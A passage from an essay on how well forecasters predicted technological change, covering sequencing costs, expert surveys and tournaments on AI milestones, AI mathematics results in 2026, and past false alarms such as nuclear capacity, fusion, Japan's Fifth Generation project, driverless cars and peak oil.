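Since October 2011 the cost has fallen more slowly than Moore's law, which implies a drop of roughly 29% a year. Much of the decline since then came in one step between April and July 2015, when the estimated cost dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 as sequencing centers began to use the HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines from the American company Illumina. The gain came from running many machines side by side with almost the same chemistry as before, and a gain of that kind is hard to repeat every year.

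Advertised prices have fallen sooner than these estimates. Illumina puts the cost of a human genome at $200,000 in 2009 and $1,000 in 2014. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) notes that the $1,000 figure depended on a laboratory sequencing thousands of genomes a year for four years, and left out any markup, the analysis of the results, and overheads such as electricity. NHGRI's estimates also leave out most of the analysis. Since 2022 manufacturers have advertised genomes for $200 and then $100, but NHGRI's series ends in May 2022, so it can't be used to check those prices.

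### Cheap genomes and slow medicine

The 1988 committee expected detailed maps of the genome to "quickly lead to major human health benefits". It said doctors could gain new ways to diagnose and treat hereditary cancers, Alzheimer's disease, manic-depressive illness, Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis. The committee gave no date for these benefits, so nobody can score the forecast properly. It also conceded that scientists would not know what most genes do until many decades after they had the sequence.

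Francis Collins, who led the American project from 1993, was more specific. In a lecture published in 1999, he imagined a doctor's appointment in 2010 at which a healthy 23-year-old man with high cholesterol takes a battery of genetic tests, and the results guide his choice of drugs and his efforts to prevent disease. In 2010, Collins acknowledged that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Schloss said the same year that sequencing tools still needed improvement before clinics could use them routinely. Sequencing a genome then cost less than $40,000, and a year later NHGRI put the cost below $8,000.

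Cheaper sequencing did not close the gap quickly. In December 2014, with the $1,000 genome in sight, the NIH director's blog still discussed exploring its promise for diagnosis (Bio-IT World, *Genome Sequencing Exploring the Diagnostic Promise*, 2014). Wetterstrand and LoTempio cite a March 2020 Economist article titled "Genomics took a long time to fulfil its promise". Collins, by then director of NIH, told The Scientist that the project had been "transformative" and pointed to the increasing use of personalized medicine. That may well be true, but increasing use is much less than the routine appointment he had imagined for 2010.

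One reason for the delay is that a genome sequence is hard to interpret. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand report that researchers have found strong statistical links between more than 70,000 genetic variants and human traits, but that most of these findings remain poorly understood. Medical use also requires more work than research does. A cancer laboratory may cover a patient's genome more than 90 times, three times the coverage in NHGRI's estimates, and someone must then interpret the result.

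A hospital planner in 2000 who relied on the project leaders' predictions about medicine would have prepared for genetic testing too early, while a laboratory planner who extended the cost trend would have budgeted far too much for sequencing after 2008. Advice to expect faster change would have improved the laboratory's budget but led the hospital to prepare even earlier.

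## Surprise without a trend break: expert forecasts of AI

Forecasters of sequencing costs had a series of prices to extend, and the break in that series is easy to see. Forecasts of AI are often about milestones instead, such as the year in which a program will write a passable school essay. Since 2016, AI has surprised specialists many times, usually by reaching milestones early. A milestone has no trend of its own, so if it arrives early, either progress sped up or forecasters misjudged how far steady progress would reach. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of progress that existed before the surprise.

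### Asking researchers for dates

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would be as likely as not to have reached each of 32 milestones. About 21% replied, or 352 people. In June 2023 Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that were late, and concluded that the forecasts had been "just right" overall. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and by his grading it did. The only outcome outside their 90% ranges was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

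The researchers underestimated AI's progress in language and overestimated it in games and robotics, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. AI was earlier than they forecast at transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions, but later at folding laundry, phone banking and several video games.

Alexander's grading also came too soon to be final, because only 11 of the 32 milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier. AI could have reached any of the other 21 early, but none could be overdue yet. The largest change so far is in mathematics. The 2016 median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI proved much harder ones in 2026.

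Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. By June 2023, nine milestones had been reached earlier than the new median forecasts, and none had come late or on time. For eight of the nine, the respondents had thought such an early date less than 10% likely.

The count is partly an artifact of when the forecasts were made and graded. None of the new medians was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when Grace sent out her questions. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to play at that level in 2027. Mistakes like that reflect how well the researchers followed the news, or how people react to a question that seems too easy, rather than a failure to predict the milestones.

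Five other tasks came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. These were real forecasting failures, although all five came from a single product. The researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

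Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. In both surveys, they put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The median forecast slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022, halfway between the six-year slip expected if respondents had named the same number of years again and the zero expected if they had kept their old dates. Naming the same number each time is a form of status quo extrapolation, because it assumes, in effect, that the years since the last survey brought the task no closer. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel did well partly by luck.

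The median dates for human-level AI moved even less at first. Grace asked about it in two ways: when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do so in every occupation. The 2016 figures in this table are from Alexander, and the later ones are from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that describes the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

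| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, which included GPT-3 and heavy investment, the first date barely moved and the second moved 26 years later. Then both moved much earlier in a single year. But the two questions mean nearly the same thing, and their answers differ by about 70 to 100 years. Researchers whose answers depend so heavily on wording probably don't have a firm date in mind, so it would be unwise to read much into a 13-year shift.

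Nobody can score these dates yet, but we can ask why people changed them. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its community's date for a fairly modest kind of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and then fell steeply around April 2022. That month Google described PaLM, a language model that was technically no more advanced than GPT-3 but was trained with more computing power and performed better. Earlier research had suggested it would, because language models had improved in a regular way as developers used more computing power. One forecaster who moved to an earlier date explained that "even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty."

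This change of mind is reasonable if the forecasters had doubted that the trend would last. But a large revision after a trend only continues means that they had given the trend little weight. This is the clearest case in AI of surprise without a trend break.

### A mathematics test and a tournament

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in 2021 in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, they expected 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, but the best score was 67.5%. AI progressed more slowly than they expected on one benchmark, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading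 images.

When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected that score to nearly double in little more than a year, but it rose sevenfold. The benchmark was only a few months old, so they had no trend to follow. They could have reasoned from the steadier improvement of language models in general, but it was hard to know how much that improvement would raise scores on mathematics problems.

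From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. These forecasters had less excuse than those in the previous test, because the jump on MATH had just happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

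| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. They clearly weren't independent, because language models became much better at reasoning in general, and that raised all four at once. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. They are still evidence against the accuracy of both groups, and stronger evidence against the superforecasters.

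Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 600,000. The machines captured about 10,000.

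In both fields the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results therefore don't show that specialists are better forecasters, since they may just be more optimistic about the technologies they work on.

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend. Combining the forecasts made them much more accurate. There was weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the extended trend.

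According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these two methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions reward people who expect little change, so the superforecasters could match the specialists overall despite giving less than half as much probability to what happened in AI. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with how dangerous participants thought AI or other threats would be by 2100, so we can't tell from the results who is right about the longer term.

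### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on AI in 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where several measures would stand at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results. The first five rows of the table are benchmarks. Revenue is annualized, so it gives the current rate of sales as a yearly figure.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
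|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
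| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

A no-change forecast would have been further off than the forecasters' predictions on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but closer on public concern. The forecasters also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and these were fairly well calibrated. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of respondents gave a range that contained the result. For revenue, only 58% did.

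The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench most, expecting a gain of 27 percentage points when the actual gain was 47. The reasons some of them gave suggest that they thought of the test as hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench may be useful to hackers. Extending the trend would not have corrected this second mistake, which was about how companies would behave.

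On SWE-bench Verified, survey respondents expected a gain of 16 points, and the score rose by 9. Some had argued that scores climb quickly in the steep middle of an S-curve, which is often true, but at 72% the score may already have been past the middle. The Epoch AI reviewer made a similar mistake with FrontierMath. After OpenAI's o3 model suddenly raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the reviewer predicted a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. The survey's median forecast was about 30% below the final score before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards.

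Revenue is the best candidate for a real upward break from the trend. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the three companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so even that forecast would have been more than a third too low. However, these companies had been selling AI products for only a few years, so it is hard to say how much year-to-year variation is ordinary.

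The forecasters' record on risk was mixed. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for the ability to act autonomously, and it raised both. The median forecast for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear threats was only 30%, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise.

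The respondents were not typical forecasters. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the median researcher in the 2023 survey expected this in 2047. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the results give little reason to think that people who expect fast progress forecast AI better. Respondents also forecast only one year ahead, and mostly scores that people were already tracking, a much easier task than the 2022 tournament.

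The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped write Epoch AI's review, made bolder predictions. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. The group had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was still 80.9%.

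The group graded its own scenario, but the result is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. Its members had expected faster progress than almost anyone, and progress was slower than they predicted. They were still closer than the forecasters of 2021, who had foreseen about 6 of the 43 points that AI gained on MATH. But the grading covers only the first months of the scenario. The scenario's most dramatic claims depend on AI later speeding up its own development, and being roughly right about test scores in 2025 is weak evidence for them.

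### Task lengths in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a measure kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

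On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI had made most of the gain that the panel expected over more than eight months.

The panelists expected progress to continue, and their medians fit the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. METR had reported in 2025 that task lengths had doubled at about that rate since 2019, and faster in the latest data. Following the long-run trend would have been sensible if the recent speed had been a fluke. One new model isn't enough evidence to rule that out. Results arrive in jumps, whenever a company releases a model and METR tests it, so even a forecast that has the average pace exactly right will be too low just after a large jump.

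### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP's organizers asked when AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median probability among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

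AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

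These events do not show that the panel's 10% and 20% were wrong, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because, under this rule, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He was right about that, since neither 2026 proof can qualify before late 2028. The delay for the Poincaré conjecture was about seven years, and with a delay that long, even the 2030 question would resolve as no.

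Some of the panel's caution was therefore about paperwork, and nobody can tell how much. But many experts with low forecasts also doubted that AI could do the mathematics, and they were wrong. They wrote that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs or that current language models could not be creative enough. The Clay Institute's president had made the same mistake in June 2025, saying that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

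The panel's medians are also close to a simple base rate. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year, which, counted from the survey, gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The panel's medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. Many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned the rate of one in 25 years. Up to 2030, the panel expected AI to solve or help with these problems about as often as mathematicians had been solving them without it.

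Mayland thought even that rate was too high, because the problems are about 100 years old on average, much older than the prize. If one of seven problems was solved in a century, the chance of solving one of the remaining six should be under 1% a year, or roughly 4% by 2030. Yet he gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

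Hassabis was right about the problem and about two months early, though a competitor solved it first. As with the sequencing machines that were nearly on sale in 2007, people close to the work knew something that was not in the historical record. Some panelists dismissed the statement as corporate talk, which was not unreasonable, since people who build AI have often promised too much and outsiders can't easily tell a good tip from a sales pitch.

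Forecasters stayed cautious even after Navier–Stokes was solved. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel saw a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In mid-2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Alpöge's proof would not clearly meet those requirements, because he guided the search himself, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Events with a 10% chance do happen, so the superforecasters' figure alone proves little. But these guesses all erred in the same direction, as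 the tournament's forecasts of AI had.

Part of the surprise may have had nothing to do with AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a different proof of the hypothesis without AI, in a draft of more than 900 pages that he says is far from ready and has problems. If his proof holds up, the hypothesis was closer to being proved than mathematicians thought, even without AI.

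Measured by how often AI solves famous problems, the trend clearly broke. Williams dates the first solution of a "somewhat famous" problem by a language model to May 2026. Navier–Stokes followed in September, OpenAI's release of 706 significant results in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI had solved no such problems up to 2025, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that record would have predicted none.

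But such a count would jump even if AI's mathematical ability were rising steadily. If the famous problems are all very hard and of roughly similar difficulty, a steadily improving system solves none of them for years and then several in quick succession. There were signs of partial progress along the way. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had the proof.

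No scale of difficulty runs from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis, so we cannot tell whether AI progress suddenly accelerated or climbed steadily past a cluster of hard problems. FrontierMath came closest to such a scale in 2025. Several panelists cited AI's score of less than 10% on the benchmark's hardest tier as a reason for low odds. A forecaster could have extrapolated that score into 2026, but nobody knew what score would mean that a Millennium problem was within reach.

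## Predicted breaks that did not come

Forecasters who raised false alarms were wrong in different ways. Some of the changes they predicted never happened, and others happened after the stated date. In other cases engineers built what they had promised, but few people used it. Until a late change arrives, it looks the same as one that will never happen, so a case can move from the first group to the second, and "never" here means "not by the end of 2026".

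Famous wrong predictions by individuals are remembered partly because they were so wrong. False alarms from agencies and panels are a fairer comparison for the International Energy Agency's solar projections, because making forecasts with numbers and dates is part of these bodies' work.

### A thousand gigawatts of nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett) gives the capacity in May 1994 as 99 GW, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives 98 GW for 2000. The forecast was 8 to 15 times too high, about as wrong as the IEA's worst solar projections.

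The commission's 1962 projections of nuclear capacity were too low: 5 GW by 1970 and 40 GW by 1980, against actual figures of about 7 and 52. Then utilities began to order reactors in large numbers. Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* reports that they planned 30 plants with about 25 GW in the first nine and a half months of 1967, and that the commission kept raising its long-range projection. Its forecasts went from too low to far too high, as those of Intel's engineers did for clock speeds.

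Capacity in 1972 was about 15 GW, so reaching the forecast range required growth of 15–18% a year for 28 years. In terms of growth rates, the commission's forecast extended a boom and even allowed for some slowdown. But the commission also predicted that nuclear power would sharply change the electricity supply.

About half of the error came from slower growth in electricity demand, which had little to do with reactors. Total American generating capacity was about 400 GW in 1972, and electricity use had been growing by roughly 7% a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 2,700 GW in 2000, and the commission's nuclear forecast would have been 31% to 56% of it. But demand growth slowed in the mid-1970s, and total capacity in 2000 was only about 810 GW, less than the low end of the nuclear forecast alone. The slowdown accounts for a factor of about 3.3. The rest of the error came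 from nuclear power's share of capacity, which was only 12%.

The commission had reasons to expect a larger share. Fuel was supposed to cost almost nothing, and the navy had already proved the reactor type in submarines. Manufacturers were also selling plants at fixed prices, but at a loss, so buyers could learn little from the prices about what a reactor really cost. Up to 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five plants of 500 megawatts or more. Costs then rose with experience, as they did throughout the industry's later history.

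The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came too late to explain most of the shortfall, though people often blame it. Gielecki and Hewlett report that utilities placed their last reactor order in 1978 and never completed any unit ordered after 1973. Forecasters were slow to notice. The GAO, Congress's auditor, cited expectations from just before the accident that implied 340 GW by 2000. In another GAO scenario, the government issued no new construction permits, and capacity still peaked at 152 GW, about 50% more than the country ever built.

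The Atomic Energy Commission also had an interest in promoting nuclear power. Its Forecasting Branch produced *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), but Congress had told the agency to promote a nuclear industry. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* describes how it subsidized small prototype reactors for that purpose in the 1950s. Low forecasts would have been awkward for it, although it did produce one in 1962.

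### RAND's panel and the year 2000

RAND's first published Delphi study covered many technologies that had no sales or orders to extrapolate. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, and 82 took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel gave probabilities that each of 49 developments would happen in successive periods. From these, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member thought a development had an even chance of happening. Between rounds, they showed members how the group had answered and the dissenters' reasons.

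| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective contraception by pill or another cheap method | 1970 | 1970–1983 | The pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station by 2026 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not by 2026 |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2026 |

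Three-quarters of the panel expected each of the last three by 2000.

The space panel gave very narrow ranges for the next 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The panel expected a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. The timetable held as far as the first Moon landing in 1969, but then the American government cut spending on space. The panel had in effect assumed that policy would not change, as the IEA did for solar power, but the policy it started from was unusually generous.

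The panel expected population growth to slow soon. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, 65% more than in 1963. At the 1963 growth rate of about 2% a year, the population would have reached 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so a simple exponential extrapolation was more accurate than the panel's median. Growth did slow, but later than the panel expected. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the world already had 7.8 billion people, close to the 8 billion that the panel had expected in 2100.

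In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) later listed 13 of the study's forecasts as on target and 5 as big misses, but he was grading his own study and left out the dates. One of the 13 is automated language translation, which the panel expected in the early 1970s but which became good enough for everyday use only decades later. He also softened some forecasts. "Reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975, became "more reliable" ones, and the commercial production of synthetic protein for food became "synthetic proteins".

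The dates were tentative in any case. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in successive rounds, while Gordon and Helmer reworded the question and the panel's membership changed. They did not claim that the results were reliable and said that they were mapping possible futures. But a median date is still a forecast, and a planner would have read it as one.

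At least one other early panel, in a 1969 Delphi study, also made over-optimistic forecasts. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers later asked the contributors to review their predictions and found that many had lost faith in the whole exercise.

Most of the RAND study's correct predictions were about extending things that already worked in a clinic or laboratory. Surgeons had been transplanting kidneys since 1954, and the panel rightly expected organ transplants to become common. Fusion power and general immunization, by contrast, needed discoveries nobody had yet made.

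### The Fifth Generation computer

The same difference decided the outcome of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year effort, which eventually cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). A new institute, ICOT, was to build computers with many processors working in parallel. They would run on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives answers from them (ICOT, *Aim of the Project*). *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) describes the larger hope of a computer that would work out what its users wanted and then do it.

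In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book predicting that the project would largely meet its goals and that America would fall behind unless it made a similar effort. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a more careful forecast in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that the project would reach its goals for common sense and reasoning, because they needed discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told that nobody was.

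McCarthy was right on both counts. Ten years later Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe evaluated the project (1993, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*). Feigenbaum reports that the machines reached 150 million logical inferences per second, which was within the planned range and about 1,500 times the speed of a typical workstation when the project began. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Tech Monitor reported that most of the participating manufacturers had built one-off prototypes and put none into production.

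Customers had no reason to buy the machines, because ordinary processors kept getting faster and soon outperformed them. The project's planners predicted a break that did not come, partly because they underestimated this existing trend. Parallel chips became standard only after clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, and without logic programming.

The forecast of Japanese dominance had meanwhile led the United States, Britain and the European Community to start their own programs. The US Defense Department spent about $1 billion on its ten-year program, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project, partly to build tanks that could navigate by themselves.

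### Researchers and carmakers

Individual AI researchers had been making bolder predictions since the 1950s. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but he said he had been misquoted. By the end of 2026 AI could do a great deal, but not all human work.

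Simon and Minsky had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and assumed the remaining problems would be solved at a similar rate. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The government used his report to justify ending support for AI research at most British universities. Lighthill was right about the previous decade, but the cuts left Britain with fewer people who could contribute to later progress.

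Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, made a narrower prediction in 2016. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was obvious that AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in 2026. AI now matches or beats specialists on some narrow tasks, and many hospitals use it, but they still employ radiologists and are training more. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and said he had meant only image analysis.

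His prediction therefore belongs mainly with the changes that became technically possible but did not come into use. The same is true of Francis Collins's forecast that genetic tests would guide routine medical appointments by 2010.

Carmakers set firm dates for driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels. General Motors planned to start a ride service in 2019. Ford closed its main self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Google's sister company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but an observer in 2022 might still have judged the whole idea a failure. By spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and it has expanded further since.

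Driverless taxis therefore arrived late, though not very late, and the companies that delivered them were not the ones that had predicted the dates. Private cars are further behind. An ordinary buyer still can't get one that drives itself everywhere, in all conditions, without a person ready to take over.

A few well-known quotations are poor evidence of how well individuals predict, so the software engineer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their old predictions. He found 10% of Patrick Dixon's correct, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Kurzweil's accuracy is often given as 86%, and Luu graded the same list of predictions that is cited for that figure. The gap shows how much the grade of a vague prediction depends on the grader. But Kurzweil was clearly wrong when he predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising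 by more than a year every year. In the United States it had been rising by about 0.2 years a year.

Luu also looked at some people he remembered as having good records, so that group is not a fair sample. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

### Oil that peaked on time

Peak oil is harder to class. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert reasoned that the output of a limited resource starts at zero, rises, and must return to zero, and that the area under the curve cannot exceed the total amount that can be recovered. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, output peaks when half of the oil is gone. In its later mathematical form, cumulative production is

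Q(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − T))),

where U is the total recoverable amount, k sets how steep the curve is, and T is the year of the peak.

Hubbert calculated that American oil output would peak around 1965 if total recoverable oil was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil would delay the peak by only five years because consumption was growing so fast. Many in the industry rejected his forecast, but output peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Anyone who had extended the earlier growth would have been badly wrong for nearly four decades.

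Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with pressurized water. American output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The United States has now produced well over 200 billion barrels in total. In Hubbert's curve, U is a fixed quantity, but the amount of oil companies can recover depends on prices and methods.

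Official forecasters also failed to predict the shale boom. In 2010 the US Energy Information Administration expected US oil output to level off at a little over 6 million barrels a day, less than half the level it later reached. The same boom ended the decline that Hubbert's followers were extrapolating.

The false alarm is clearer for the world as a whole. Hubbert predicted that global oil production would peak around 2000, and in 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected conventional oil to start declining before 2010. They were partly right, since production of conventional crude roughly stopped growing in the mid-2000s. But total oil production, which is what mattered to anyone planning for a shortage, was considerably higher in 2025 than in 2005.

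### Why the dates slipped

| Prediction | Due | Position at the end of 2026 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 825 GW of American nuclear power | 2000 | Still about 100 GW | Never |
| Fusion power | 1986 | No power station | Never |
| Machines that can do any human work | 1985 | Much of it, not all | Never |
| Global peak in oil output | About 2000 | Output higher than then | Never |
| Automated translation | Early 1970s | In everyday use | Late |
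| Computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Since 1997 | Late |
| Driverless taxis | 2019–2021 | Working in a number of cities | Late |
| Fast parallel machines for logic programming | 1992 | Built on time, never sold widely | Capability without use |
| AI in place of radiologists | 2021 or 2026 | AI assists, radiologists remain | Capability without use |

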